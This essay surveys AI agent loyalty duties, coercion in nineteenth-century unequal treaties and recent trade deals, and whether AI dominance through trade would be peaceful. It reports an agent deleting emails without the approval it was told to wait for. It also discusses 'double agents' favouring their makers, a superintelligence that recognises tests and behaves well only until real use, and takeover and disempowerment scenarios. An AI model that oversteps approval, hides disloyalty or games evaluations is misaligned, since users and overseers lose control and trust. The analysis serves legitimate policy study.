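The law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating companies such as Facebook, Google and Twitter as "information fiduciaries". They would owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, much as doctors and lawyers do, because users hand over personal data and have little control over what happens to it.

Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, object that the directors of these companies already owe duties to shareholders. If a company makes its money by watching its users, its directors can't serve the users without hurting the shareholders. Khan and Pozen also fear that Balkin's proposal would make people complacent about the platforms' power and less willing to regulate them in other ways.

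*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) defends the model against such critics, and Benthall and Shekman respond to the point about shareholders. Directors have to obey the law, which would include a legal duty to users, even when breaking it would be profitable, and fines and a damaged reputation hurt shareholders too. The European Union has already imposed such a duty on data intermediaries, firms that help people exercise their rights over their data. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, add that companies in health care and finance already balance duties to patients or clients against duties to shareholders.

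This answers the legal objection well but is weaker on incentives, because a fine matters to shareholders only if someone is likely to catch the company. It also doesn't address Khan and Pozen's worry about power, since a canal company that never misused the farmer's data would still own the canal.

### Proposals for loyal AI

AI chatbots currently owe their users no fiduciary duty, according to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), and the companies behind them often have reasons to be disloyal. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that companies routinely add their own instructions to what the user types, and that secret instructions could conflict with what the user wants. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of an AI travel agent that books a partner company's expensive hotel without mentioning cheaper hotels with better reviews.

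They propose a duty of loyalty for the companies that develop and deploy such agents. The duty can't fall on the software, which isn't a legal person and has no money to pay damages. The companies would have to disclose commercial ties that might influence the agent, and they couldn't let it steer users toward the companies' own products in ways that materially harm users' interests. They could use what the agent learned only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. The agent would have to ask the user before taking some high-stakes actions.

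Loyalty also requires knowing what is good for the user. Benthall and Shekman say that before designers try to make a system loyal, they should establish what setting it will work in, whom it serves and what those people's best interests are. A designer could infer people's interests from their behavior, but people may want a fiduciary when they are bad at looking after themselves. The law sometimes supplies a standard instead. Trustees, for example, generally have to invest as a prudent investor would, and needn't follow a beneficiary's political objections to certain businesses. An AI held to that standard might sell the farm at a price the farmer would have refused, because a prudent investor would have taken it. An AI that only obeyed instructions wouldn't do that, but it would have no guidance in situations the instructions didn't cover.

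American legislators have started drafting such duties. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act, which concerns agents that people authorize to act for them on large online platforms. According to his office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), an agent couldn't benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would also have to keep real-time records of what it did. Providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could remove repeat offenders. The bill was still a discussion draft in August.

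Nobody could waive these duties, although ordinary fiduciary law allows informed consent to excuse a conflict. If waivers were allowed, a company could get out of the duties with a clause that nobody reads.

The North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would forbid companies from designing chatbots that influence users against their own best interests. It follows a 2025 bill with a similar duty of loyalty, which was still in committee when the Wake Forest Law Review's *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026) discussed it. The new bill would also make users confirm at the start of every interaction, for instance by clicking a button, that they understand they are talking to a machine. People who spend 14 seconds on terms of service will probably learn little from this step.

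Neither bill would do much for the farmer. A land buyer isn't the farmer's agent, and the farmer may never use its chatbot.

### Who would notice a breach?

In February 2026 an AI security researcher at Meta reported that her agent had deleted emails, although she had told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval. She could see that the emails were gone, but if an agent sells a farm for $300,000 when it could have got $700,000, the farmer sees only that the sale went through.

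Genasci Smith and colleagues think private lawsuits wouldn't be enough to enforce a duty of loyalty, because users can't see the breaches and each one usually does them little harm. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) doubts that regulators could enforce one yet either. Records of an agent's actions don't reliably show why it took them, and an honest mistake about what the user wanted may look the same as favoritism toward the agent's maker.

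The gap in ability makes this worse. If the farmer's agent is far more capable than any person, no human expert could tell whether $300,000 was the best available price. Another AI could check the price, but someone would then have to check that AI's work.

The strict rule about conflicts helps here, because a supervisor who can't judge an agent's decisions can still find out who benefits from them. An auditor can discover that the agent's developer owns shares in the mining company without knowing what the land is worth. Lange similarly wants companies to separate the staff who design an assistant's behavior from those responsible for keeping users engaged, and to keep records for independent reviewers.

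But Lange also explains why an AI's judgment is harder to separate from its maker's interests than a financial adviser's advice is from a commission. If a developer trains an assistant partly to keep people using it, the developer's interest helps shape the assistant's judgment. An AI could also pick up unintended goals in training, which a register of shareholdings would not reveal.

Researchers can test an agent's conduct directly, as *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) tries to do. They might ask the agent to sell an imaginary farm whose true value they know, and check whether it finds the best buyer. This would catch careless agents and crude favoritism. But a superintelligence that wanted to deceive its user could probably recognize the test and behave well until it was handling a real sale.

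### A representative for the farmer

Suppose the farmer has an AI agent as capable as the company's. It can find the lithium in the satellite images, simulate the 400 clauses and estimate what the company would pay. The company loses most of its advantage in knowledge and reasoning, but it keeps its power. If it owns the only canal, the farmer still has to sell, even with an agent that can explain why.

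The agent, too, is more capable than the farmer, so a farmer who can't tell whether the company's contract is a trap can't easily tell whether the agent is right to recommend it. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn of "double agents" that claim to serve the user while favoring "shadow principals", such as the agent's developer or an advertiser. They add that the better an agent serves people, the more they trust it, and the more it could hurt them if it turned on them.

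This is still an improvement, because the agent's interests needn't oppose the farmer's, as the company's do in every sale. Since the agent acts for the farmer, the law can impose a duty of loyalty on its provider without making a buyer bargain against itself. The agent would do a job like that of the independent solicitor under *Etridge*, with the advantage that it could understand the contract.

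### Adviser, coach or delegate

The farmer has to decide how much to leave to the agent. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade colored chips in groups of three. Each person played three games, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and could choose on every turn whether to use it. The researchers measured what share of the maximum possible gain each group captured. Groups in an earlier experiment had captured 53.7 percent without AI.

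| Role | What the AI did | Change in the group's share of the maximum gain | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Suggested a move that the player could change or ignore | +0.6 points | 44% |
| Coach | Commented on a move that the player had drafted | +2.6 points | 15% |
| Delegate | Made the move itself, with no veto | +8.4 points | 19% |

The other 21 percent preferred no AI. People who liked the adviser often said it left them in control, but it hardly improved their results. The delegate's advantage was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for having tested three roles.

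Zhu and colleagues think that people filtered out much of the AI's good advice. Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29 percent of the time, making the trade smaller more often than larger. Only 30 percent of coached players changed their draft after the AI commented on it. But filtering doesn't explain everything, because among the trades that went through, those that began with the adviser's help created almost as much value as those the delegate proposed. The bigger difference was in the offers people made without any AI. These were better in the delegate games, and the researchers aren't sure why.

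The experiment's conditions also favored the delegate over the adviser. The AI took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left players less time to think about its advice, and nobody had told them that it traded better than people. A farmer with a week to consider an offer and good evidence of the adviser's record might make better use of its advice.

A larger gain for the group doesn't necessarily mean a larger gain for the person with the agent. In the delegate games, players who never let the AI make an offer captured 21.8 percent of the maximum on average, while those who did captured 20.1 percent. This is reassuring for people worried about predatory agents, but less so for a farmer hiring one to get a higher price.

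Delegating without a veto also changes what the farmer consents to, since the farmer agrees only to appoint the agent, and the agent agrees to the sale. Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent's deal goes through only if the user doesn't cancel it within a set period. This would suit a farm sale better than a long series of chip trades, because the farmer has just one deal to review. Even a farmer who can't judge the price may have good reasons to cancel, such as not wanting a mine beside the family graves.

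### Skill at giving instructions

An agent also has to know what its user wants. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for AI agents, which then bargained as buyers and sellers. They compared the results with those of people bargaining for themselves in the same market. If anything, the results varied more with agents, even though the agents were similar.

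When the researchers matched the agents with different opponents, the results depended systematically on who had written each agent's instructions. This mattered as much as the information and code that the agents shared, and often more. People's gender and personality helped predict how well their agents did, although the agents had no information about them. Some of these patterns were the reverse of those between human bargainers. Imas, Lee and Misra call the ability to get an AI agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency".

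So the same model wouldn't protect every farmer in the valley equally. One farmer might write "get me a good price", while another might set a minimum price, ask the agent to look for other buyers and explain which fields matter most. The company would have specialists to write its instructions and thousands of earlier purchases to learn from.

This may matter less as agents improve. A very capable agent could interview the farmer for an hour and notice what the instructions left out. The farmer would depend less on skill at writing instructions and more on the agent's judgment about what the farmer wants, which is hard for anyone else to check. The interview would also give a disloyal agent a good opportunity to talk the farmer into wanting the deal it preferred.

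### When would consent mean something?

A duty of loyalty could make the farmer's consent meaningful in the way a patient's is. The farmer wouldn't have to understand every clause, as long as whoever recommended the deal had no stake in it and someone independent could confirm that. The company can't meet the first condition while it is buying the land for itself.

A representative can meet it, but only if other conditions hold too. The representative has to be roughly as capable as the company's AI. The farmer has to be able to tell it what matters and set limits that the farmer understands. The farmer also needs a good enough alternative that refusing is realistic, which may mean another source of water, other buyers or government help.

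Most of these conditions are hard to meet but possible to check. Farmers may not notice that their agent is weak, and Anthropic's employees apparently didn't in Project Deal, but a testing service could compare agents on the same sales. Anybody can see whether there is a second source of water. Loyalty is the hardest to check, because a disloyal agent could pass the same tests as a loyal one, and a more capable agent could hide its disloyalty better.

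The farmer can limit the damage by trusting the agent with less. For example, the farmer could let it accept only cash offers of at least $600,000, with no continuing terms. The farmer could also ask an agent from another developer to look for better bids. The first agent could still hide a $900,000 bid, but it couldn't sell the land for $200,001.

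## How treaties between unequal states have been judged

States of very unequal power have bargained with each other for centuries, usually with no court that could set aside a bad deal. The best-known examples are the "unequal treaties" that Western powers made with China and Japan in the nineteenth century. China signed after losing a war, and Japan accepted several of the same terms without a battle.

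### China and the Treaty of Nanjing

The Qing dynasty, which then ruled China, let British merchants trade only at Canton and only through licensed Chinese firms. Britain wanted tea and silk, but China bought few British goods, so private traders made up the difference by selling opium from British India. Opium was illegal in China. In March 1839 an imperial commissioner, Lin Zexu, confined the foreign merchants to their quarter of Canton until they surrendered their opium, and then destroyed more than 20,000 chests of it. Britain sent a fleet to demand compensation.

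China was entitled to ban and seize opium. Britain had a better complaint about China's confinement of British subjects, but the confinement lasted only weeks and hardly justified Britain's later demands.

In January 1841 negotiators drafted a settlement that gave Britain Hong Kong and $6 million. Both governments rejected it. The British government wanted more, and the emperor thought it gave away too much. By August 1842 the British had blocked the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing, and their warships were ready to attack Nanjing. China would probably have lost Nanjing if it had refused to sign, whereas Britain could have refused and either kept fighting or gone home without putting London at risk.

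The Treaty of Nanjing, signed aboard a British warship, opened five ports to British trade, gave Britain Hong Kong and made China pay $21 million in silver. Of that, $12 million was for Britain's war costs, $6 million was for the opium, and only $3 million was for debts that Chinese merchants owed.

Agreements the following year fixed China's import duties at roughly 5 percent and gave Britain extraterritoriality, so British consuls, not Chinese judges, tried British subjects accused of crimes in China. Britain also became a "most favored nation", which meant it would automatically get any privilege China later granted another country.

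### Japan and the American ships

Japan had restricted foreign trade even more tightly. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, with four warships and a letter from the president asking for trade and supplies. He refused to leave for Nagasaki, the port where Japan dealt with foreigners, and said he would come back for an answer, with a larger force if necessary. He returned in February 1854 with about twice as many ships. This was gunboat diplomacy, the use of warships to get concessions, whether or not they fire.

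Japan could have refused and fought, but its coastal guns were far weaker than Perry's, and ships brought much of Edo's food through the bay where he had anchored. If Perry had left without a treaty, the United States would have lost only a convenient place to buy coal. His orders allowed him to use force only in self-defense, but the Japanese didn't know that, and they had heard about China's defeat in the Opium War.

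The Treaty of Kanagawa of March 1854 gave the Americans fairly little. Their ships could buy supplies at two ports, Japan would help shipwrecked sailors, and a consul could live at Shimoda. The United States also became a most favored nation.

The consul, Townsend Harris, negotiated a much broader treaty in 1858. He had no fleet for most of the talks. Instead, he argued that Britain and France, which were fighting China again, would soon bring fleets to Japan and demand worse terms. This was more a warning than a threat, since he was describing what others would do, but Japan was talking to him only because of Perry. The Harris Treaty opened more ports to trade, fixed Japan's tariffs and let American consuls try Americans. It also banned opium imports and promised American mediation if Japan quarreled with a European power. The Netherlands, Russia, Britain and France got similar treaties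 within months.

| Term | China, 1842–43 | Japan, 1854–58 | What kind of term it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ports | Five | Two for supplies, then more for trade | Trade, mostly at the stronger side's request |
| Payment | $21 million | None | Price for peace |
| Territory | Hong Kong | None | Price for peace and surrender of jurisdiction |
| Fixed import duties | Roughly 5 percent | 20 percent on most kinds of goods | Surrender of control over taxes |
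| Consular courts | Yes | Yes, from 1858 | Surrender of jurisdiction |
| Most-favored-nation status for the foreign power | Yes | Yes | Trade, but a limit on later bargaining |

### How commercial clauses became a trap

The terms that seemed least burdensome at the time were among the hardest to escape. Chinese and Japanese officials seem to have worried more about foreigners traveling inland than about which courts would try them, and letting consuls try foreigners accused of crimes saved trouble. But as more foreigners arrived, there were more people whom local judges couldn't try. Fixed tariffs prevented both governments from protecting new industries or raising more money from imports. In 1866 the foreign powers also got Japan to cut most of its duties to about 5 percent.

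The most-favored-nation clauses made these terms difficult to undo. Any concession Japan made to one country extended to all the others, and Japan could withdraw it only if every country that had it agreed. In 1878 the United States agreed to let Japan set its own tariffs again, on condition that the other treaty powers did the same. Britain refused, so the agreement never took effect.

Japan's treaty with the United States allowed either side to ask for a revision after 1872 but gave neither a right to withdraw. When Japanese envoys asked for a revision, Western governments answered that they wouldn't put their citizens under Japanese courts until Japan had a legal system like their own. Japan wrote new legal codes and built a modern army and navy. In 1894 Britain agreed to give up its consular courts in Japan from 1899, and other countries followed. Japan regained full control of its tariffs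 in 1911.

By then Japan had imposed its own unequal treaty on Korea, in 1876. China recovered control of its tariffs later, around 1930, and Britain and the United States gave up their consular courts there only in 1943, when they needed China as an ally against Japan. Japan and China were released from these treaties because the other side had more to gain from their goodwill than from the treaties, not because they persuaded anyone that they had signed under duress.

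### Hobbes on promises made in fear

Duress would have been a poor argument under the international law of 1842. War was a lawful way to press a claim, and lawyers generally held that a defeated state had to keep its promises.

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes had defended this view in *Leviathan* (1651). In chapter 14, he considers a prisoner who promises an enemy a ransom in exchange for his life. Hobbes says the prisoner must pay unless the law forbids it, because he received his life in return for the promise. In the same way, a weaker prince who makes a "disadvantageous peace with a stronger, for feare" must keep it, unless some new and just cause of fear arises.

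Chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, extends the argument to government. Hobbes says people set up a ruler because they fear one another, and submit to a conqueror because they fear him. If fear canceled promises, he says, nobody would have a duty to obey any government.

This treats two situations that seem different as the same. Hiring a guard out of fear of robbers is different from paying the robbers. Japan signed with Harris partly out of fear of Britain, whereas China signed with Britain out of fear of Britain itself.

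Hobbes's argument about peace is stronger. If nobody could have held China to the Treaty of Nanjing, the British would have had less reason to stop at Nanjing in return for a promise, and might have taken the city and kept it. A loser whose promises aren't binding can offer a victor only what the victor could seize immediately, so a rule that protects the loser from bad treaties may prolong the war.

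But the argument assumes the war has already been lost. A rule that makes extorted treaties binding also makes extortion more profitable. The British government might have been slower to send the fleet if it had expected every concession to be worthless.

### Article 52

Governments gradually rejected the older view. Many renounced war as an instrument of policy in 1928, and the United Nations Charter of 1945 prohibited the threat or use of force except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the Charter's principles.

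This is partly consistent with Hobbes's view. *Bombs for Bargains* (Najandimanesh, 2026) explains that a peace treaty binds the loser if the winner was lawfully defending itself, however much the loser feared more fighting. But if a country attacks unlawfully and says it will stop only when the victim accepts certain terms, the treaty is void. The force needn't be the only reason the victim signed, but on Najandimanesh's reading it must have had a "decisive influence".

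Najandimanesh, who teaches law in Tehran, asked whether a settlement between Iran and the United States would be valid if Iran signed it under threat of more bombing. He thinks that depends on whether force was only the background to the talks or a means of getting consent. American officials' public threats would be evidence that it was a means.

The victim can't make a void treaty valid by accepting it later; the two states would have to make a new one freely. This is stricter than the usual rule for contracts made under duress, which lets the victim choose whether to keep the deal. It also leaves part of Hobbes's problem unsolved, since a country that is losing to an aggressor can't make a legally binding peace while the threat lasts. The drafters accepted this limitation to keep aggressors from gaining legal rights through conquest.

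### The attempt to include economic pressure

At the 1969 conference, many developing countries, some of them recently colonies, wanted "force" to cover economic and political pressure as well. A collection of government statements from AALCO, the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization, includes Sierra Leone's complaint that some former colonies were still bound by one-sided "gin-bottle" agreements. According to *Unequal Treaties Revisited* (Ding, 2026), nineteen states proposed an amendment to add such pressure, Western states insisted that "force" meant armed force, and the sponsors eventually withdrew the proposal.

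As a compromise, the conference adopted a separate declaration that "solemnly condemns" the use of military, political or economic pressure to coerce a state into a treaty (United Nations, 1969). The declaration isn't binding, and it doesn't make such a treaty void.

The Western states had a practical reason to resist a broad rule. Rich countries routinely attach conditions to loans, aid and access to their markets, and such a rule could have let a government escape almost any treaty by pointing to its poverty when it signed. English judges have rejected a general rule against unequal bargaining power for much the same reason. Unlike Article 52, however, English law does recognize some economic threats as duress.

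### Britain, Iceland and the cod

The International Court of Justice, which settles legal disputes between states, soon had to consider a treaty that Iceland had negotiated with Britain after facing the Royal Navy at sea. In 1958 Iceland claimed exclusive fishing rights up to 12 miles from its coast. British trawlers kept fishing there under the navy's protection, and there were clashes with Iceland's coastguard. In a 1961 settlement, Britain accepted the limit, with a three-year transition, and Iceland agreed to give six months' notice of any further extension and to let either side take a dispute over it to the Court.

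Iceland later announced a 50-mile limit, and Britain sued in 1972. Iceland refused to take part, but its foreign minister wrote to the Court that the 1961 agreement was made when the Royal Navy "had been using force".

The International Court of Justice (1973) said there could be little doubt that an agreement made under the threat or use of force is void. But it would not accept "a vague general charge unfortified by evidence", and it found that Britain and Iceland had negotiated on the basis of "perfect equality". The Court relied on British records of the talks, but those records do show real bargaining. Iceland had preferred arbitration and held out for about two months before agreeing that either side could go to the Court alone.

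The Mexican judge Luis Padilla Nervo thought this naive. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Padilla Nervo* (1973), he argued that the navy's "mere presence" inside the fishing limits could be pressure enough, and that a diplomatic note from a strong government can have the same effect as a threat of force. He added that some pressures leave no documentary evidence.

Perry's visit to Japan supports him, since Perry got his treaty without attacking. But if the presence of a navy were enough to invalidate a treaty, few agreements between a great power and a small coastal state would be valid. A better approach might be to make the stronger side prove that the weaker side agreed freely, as courts do when they presume undue influence. Britain could probably have met that burden, because Iceland got the 12-mile limit it had been fighting for. Iceland also had more leverage than its size suggests.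 In 1976 Britain accepted a 200-mile zone after Iceland threatened to leave NATO.

### Trade deals under tariff threats

The argument about economic pressure returned in 2025. *The America First Trade Policy in Practice* (2025) describes how the United States raised tariffs on nearly every country and many governments sought agreements to avoid the highest rates. In April, the United States announced a 49 percent tariff on goods from Cambodia, which sells more than a third of its exports to Americans. The rate had fallen to 19 percent by the time the two countries announced a trade agreement in October.

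Ding finds the agreement strikingly one-sided. Most of its provisions begin with what "Cambodia shall" do. Cambodia promises not to challenge certain American tax breaks for exporters, including at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the United States promises almost nothing in return on that point. Malaysia's agreement, from the same week, has a more even-handed clause that stops both sides from challenging such measures at the WTO. Cambodia must also act against "unfair practices" by companies that third countries own or control, a requirement Ding reads as implicitly aimed at outsiders such as China.

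Lawyers on both sides of the debate mostly agree that Article 52 doesn't cover these deals, because nobody threatened to invade, but they disagree about whether that is a defect. Ding thinks the law hasn't kept up with how powerful states now apply pressure, and Institude's *From Multilateralism to Power Politics* likewise describes the deals as coercion without military force. Cambridge University Press' *Coercion will fail but trade will endure* (2025) goes further, arguing that a forced exchange is a form of taking rather than trade. It cites Immanuel Kant's complaint that European colonizers were "confusing trade with conquest".

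The counterargument is that a country may decide who sells in its market. Cambodia could have refused and paid the tariff, which would have been painful, but far less so than losing Nanjing. The answer depends on the baseline, as it did when the company diverted the farmer's river and then made an offer. A tariff of 19 percent is a concession compared with 49 percent, but a loss compared with what Cambodia faced at the start of 2025. The United States had also promised other WTO members to keep its tariffs under agreed ceilings, so raising them wasn't just withholding a favor, though it says national security justifies the increases.

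In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the president couldn't impose tariffs by declaring a national emergency (Popli, *Supreme Court Rules Most of Trump's Tariffs Are Illegal*, 2026). Some governments had therefore made concessions to escape tariffs that the president had no legal power to impose. That strengthens the complaint that the pressure was wrongful, but it doesn't make the agreements void under Article 52. The administration kept up the pressure after the ruling. It proposed replacement tariffs on sixty economies (Atlantic Council, *Can Section 301 effectively replace IEEPA?*, 2026), and by the fall it was on its third round of broad tariffs (Reason, *Trump keeps coming up with legally dubious tariff justifications*, 2026).

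Ding sees few ways to challenge the deals. The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for a non-binding advisory opinion. Cambodia could go to the WTO and argue that a member can't sign away its right to complain there, since those disputes clarify the rules for everyone. But it would then risk retaliation from the country it signed with.

A state can also benefit from another state's use of force when it negotiates a treaty. An article on Just Security, a law and policy website, discusses whether an American minerals deal with Ukraine could be void because Russia's invasion had left Ukraine in such need. Harris was in a similar position when he used the British and French fleets to get his treaty. Najandimanesh says the coercion can come from a third state, but the treaty would be void only if that coercion procured it. Otherwise no country under attack could make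 a binding agreement with anyone who offered to help.

### What makes a treaty unequal

Lawyers applying Article 52 consider only unlawful force. Historians who call a treaty unequal usually also consider whether the obligations ran both ways, whether the weaker state lost control over its own courts or taxes, and whether it had any way to leave the treaty.

Lopsided obligations by themselves are weak evidence that the weaker state was wronged. A country that starts a war and loses it may sign a very one-sided peace without having been wronged, and American promises made the Harris Treaty look more balanced than it was. Losing jurisdiction is more serious because the weaker state loses decisions it hasn't yet had to make. Still, states sometimes give up jurisdiction willingly. Members of the European Union accept the rulings of a common court, but the same rules bind all of them, and Britain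 was able to leave.

The right to leave may be the most useful protection, because it doesn't require anyone to prove what happened during the negotiations. If Japan could have ended its treaty in 1872, it could have regained jurisdiction over foreigners without the consent of every foreign power or a modern navy. But a right to leave helps only if the weaker state can safely use it, and if Japan had canceled the treaty in 1872, the warships might have returned.

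## Judging a whole economy: is dominance gained through trade peaceful or coercive?

Suppose a company wants to buy all 100 farms in another valley. Each farm is worth $200,000 to its owner, but every sale lowers the value of each remaining farm by $1,000, because the mill loses a customer and the school loses a family. The company buys the farms one at a time. Each is worth $60,000 more to the company than to its owner, and the company splits that surplus evenly with the owner, so it pays $230,000 for the first farm and $131,000 for the last.

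Every farmer gains $30,000 by selling rather than keeping the farm that day. The company makes no threats, hides nothing and pays cash under a two-page deed. Yet the average price is only $180,500, and 69 of the 100 farmers end up with less than their farms were worth before the first sale. Munger's list comes closest to identifying the problem, because it rules out large uncompensated costs to third parties. But no single sale costs any neighbor more than $1,000, so the cost is large only when added up across all the neighbors. In the first sale, the seller gains $30,000 and the other 99 farmers lose $99,000 between them.

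A higher price would make up for the lost money, but the company would still dominate the valley. If it paid $900,000 for each farm, every farmer would be rich. The company would own every field, decide who worked there and pay most of the local taxes, so the council would probably listen to it more than to anyone else. If AI-run companies did the same across a whole country, people could end up without land, work or much influence, even though every deal had passed all six tests.

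### The case for calling it peaceful

Matthew Barnett thinks AIs could become dominant through trade without wronging anybody. An AI that can own property and earn wages can buy what it wants, and an unusually capable one would earn more. A violent takeover might fail, and even a successful war destroys things the winner could have used. People would keep their land, savings and shares, and could live on them as retired people do now. Barnett adds that AIs would have a selfish reason to leave this property alone, because each generation of AIs will eventually become obsolete and won't want to set a precedent for taking property from those who are.

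The point about precedent is the weakest part of this argument, because AIs able to agree on a rule could agree on one that protects obsolete AIs but not people.

Barnett also denies that a peaceful takeover is bad in itself. He imagines robots that act and feel happiness and pain exactly as people do, but have silicon bodies. If these robots lawfully came to own most of the world's wealth, he would see no more reason to object than if some group of humans did. Anyone who objects to AIs doing the same should therefore be able to name a morally relevant difference.

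One difference is that people are choosing what kind of AIs to create, which gives them a responsibility they don't have for strangers who get rich. We also don't know whether real AIs feel anything. But even if we accept the comparison, many people would object to a small group of humans owning nearly everything, however lawfully they got it. So although Barnett's robot example shows that the problem isn't that the owners are made of silicon, it doesn't show that concentrated ownership is harmless.

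Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue more narrowly in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that trade would give people and AIs a reason not to fight. In their model, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. A promise of peace wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it if either side broke it.

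Courts can enforce small contracts, though, such as one that trades computing time for a vaccine. If each contract is worth 3 units to each side, 1,667 of them are worth more than a successful surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who injure them. Those rights would also give AIs something to lose, so fines could deter them. Salib and Goldstein think AIs probably don't need political rights.

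The model shows that peace could last, but not that it would begin. If people expect the AIs to attack, attacking first still gets them 1,000 instead of nothing, and the same is true for the AIs. The calculation also leaves out impatience. The article says that discounting the future would generally just require more trades, but if each trade is worth even 0.1 percent less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000. Discounting hardly matters if the two sides trade thousands of times a day, but it would if they traded once a month.

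Others propose voluntary cooperation as the general rule between different kinds of intelligence. Nobody would need to know an AI's ultimate goals, as long as it could achieve them only by dealing with others who were free to refuse. Many specialized AIs would hold one another in check, much as the branches of government do under the US Constitution. Supporters accept that this works only while each participant is small. A small AI needs the rules because it gets most of what it wants through other parties, but an AI nearly as large as everyone else combined might do better by breaking them. Voluntary trade could itself produce an AI that large, which is a problem for anyone who uses this proposal to defend dominance gained through trade.

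### Mistakes add up

The case for calling this dominance peaceful assumes that people usually gain from the trades they agree to. But people make predictable mistakes, and a far more capable trader can look for them. Suppose a family makes 1,000 small deals a year with AI-run companies. It gains $10 on 900 of them and loses $100 on the other 100. The family agreed to every deal and gained from most of them, but it ends the year $1,000 poorer.

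An AI assistant could screen out bad deals only if it knew what was good for the family, and teaching AIs what is good for people is much of the problem that voluntary trade was supposed to avoid. This objection is serious but not fatal, because most people still gain from markets full of cleverer traders, even though they make mistakes. Rules such as cooling-off periods help by catching some of those mistakes, and they don't require a deep theory of what people need. How well such rules would work against a superintelligence is much less certain.

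### What "lawful" means when AIs shape the law

Barnett's scenario also depends on the law continuing to protect people after they have lost most of their economic power. He points out that everyone already relies on the law for this kind of protection, because the rest of society could easily overpower any one person. But the rest of society consists of people who need the same protection, and AIs may not need it in the same form.

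Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they can't function without people. For more than a century, about 60 percent of American output has gone to pay for labor. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AIs did all this work, governments would have less reason to care what citizens wanted. States funded by oil instead of taxes already tend to depend less on their citizens.

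This can happen without any AI plotting against anyone. Companies that profit from replacing workers will lobby for laws that make it easier, as tobacco companies lobbied for decades to protect their sales. Those laws then bring in more profit, which pays for more lobbying. Taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would help people pay their bills, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would also make people dependent on a government that no longer needed them.

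Disempowerment can be relative, where people stay rich but lose influence, or absolute, where they struggle to get food or land because AIs can outbid them. The relative kind could arise without a single bad deal. Suppose people start with 90 percent of all wealth and earn 3 percent a year on it, while AIs start with 10 percent and earn 10 percent a year. If nobody spends anything, the AIs own half of all wealth after about 33 years. After a century, people are 19 times as rich as they were but own just over 1 percent of the total. People could keep pace by owning shares in the AI companies, but not if the AIs owned themselves.

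The comparison with oil states has a limit. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it still is. This suggests that institutions can outlast the economic conditions that helped create them, although Norway has always needed Norwegians to run the country.

### Would a superintelligence bother to trade?

People who expect AIs to take what they want often say that we don't trade with ants. Some writers reply that this is mainly because we can't talk to ants. Ants could clean pipes or keep pests off crops, and a million of them would cost only a few dollars a day to feed. But we can't explain the job or offer payment, so we poison them when they come into the kitchen. AIs can talk to people, so the comparison fails.

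The comparison with ants only partly breaks down. People can communicate with dogs, but mostly they breed dogs that do what they want instead of negotiating with the ones they have. Ants that cleaned our pipes would be useful to us only until someone invented a better pipe cleaner. A superintelligence might likewise build a machine that did a person's job with less energy and fewer materials.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is better at everything can still gain by leaving some work to others. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300. In the same way, an AI might pay people to look after its computers while it did something it valued more. This works only if the AI is short of something that people don't use. An AI short of chips can save them by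 hiring people, but people need energy to live, so an AI short of energy has a reason to take the power supply and leave them without any. Trade in land and other property protects people only until they have sold it. The article presents continued trade as possible but not assured, and a superintelligence that wanted both chips and energy could easily have more reason to take people's energy than to trade with them.

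The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought justice depended on the weaker side having some power. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines rational creatures living among people but so much weaker, in body and mind, that they could never make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. People should treat them gently, he says, but wouldn't owe them justice, and the creatures couldn't own anything. Dealings with them would be "absolute command on the one side, and servile obedience on the other".

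If Hume is right, a superintelligence that nobody could resist would be taking the farmer's land and choosing to leave some money behind, rather than buying it. Many philosophers reject his conclusion because it seems to deny justice to anyone too disabled to fight back. Hume remarked that Europeans had been tempted to see the Indians as creatures too weak to be owed justice, and had thrown off all restraint in treating them. But showing that the strong owe justice to the weak doesn't give the strong a motive to provide it.

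### Four cases of a selfish superintelligence

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) looks for such a motive in self-interest alone. He imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing for people and wants their zinc to make paperclips. Thompson then weakens people's position one step at a time.

| People's position | What the AI does | When it does something worse |
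|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | Trades | Steals if punishing it would cost people more than the theft |
| They can't punish theft but can move to a rival AI | Skims some of the zinc | Steals everything if it is impatient |
| They can't punish theft or leave | Taxes them | Steals everything if it is impatient |
| They face an AI with only one chance to take from them | Pays in advance | Ignores them if it is impatient |

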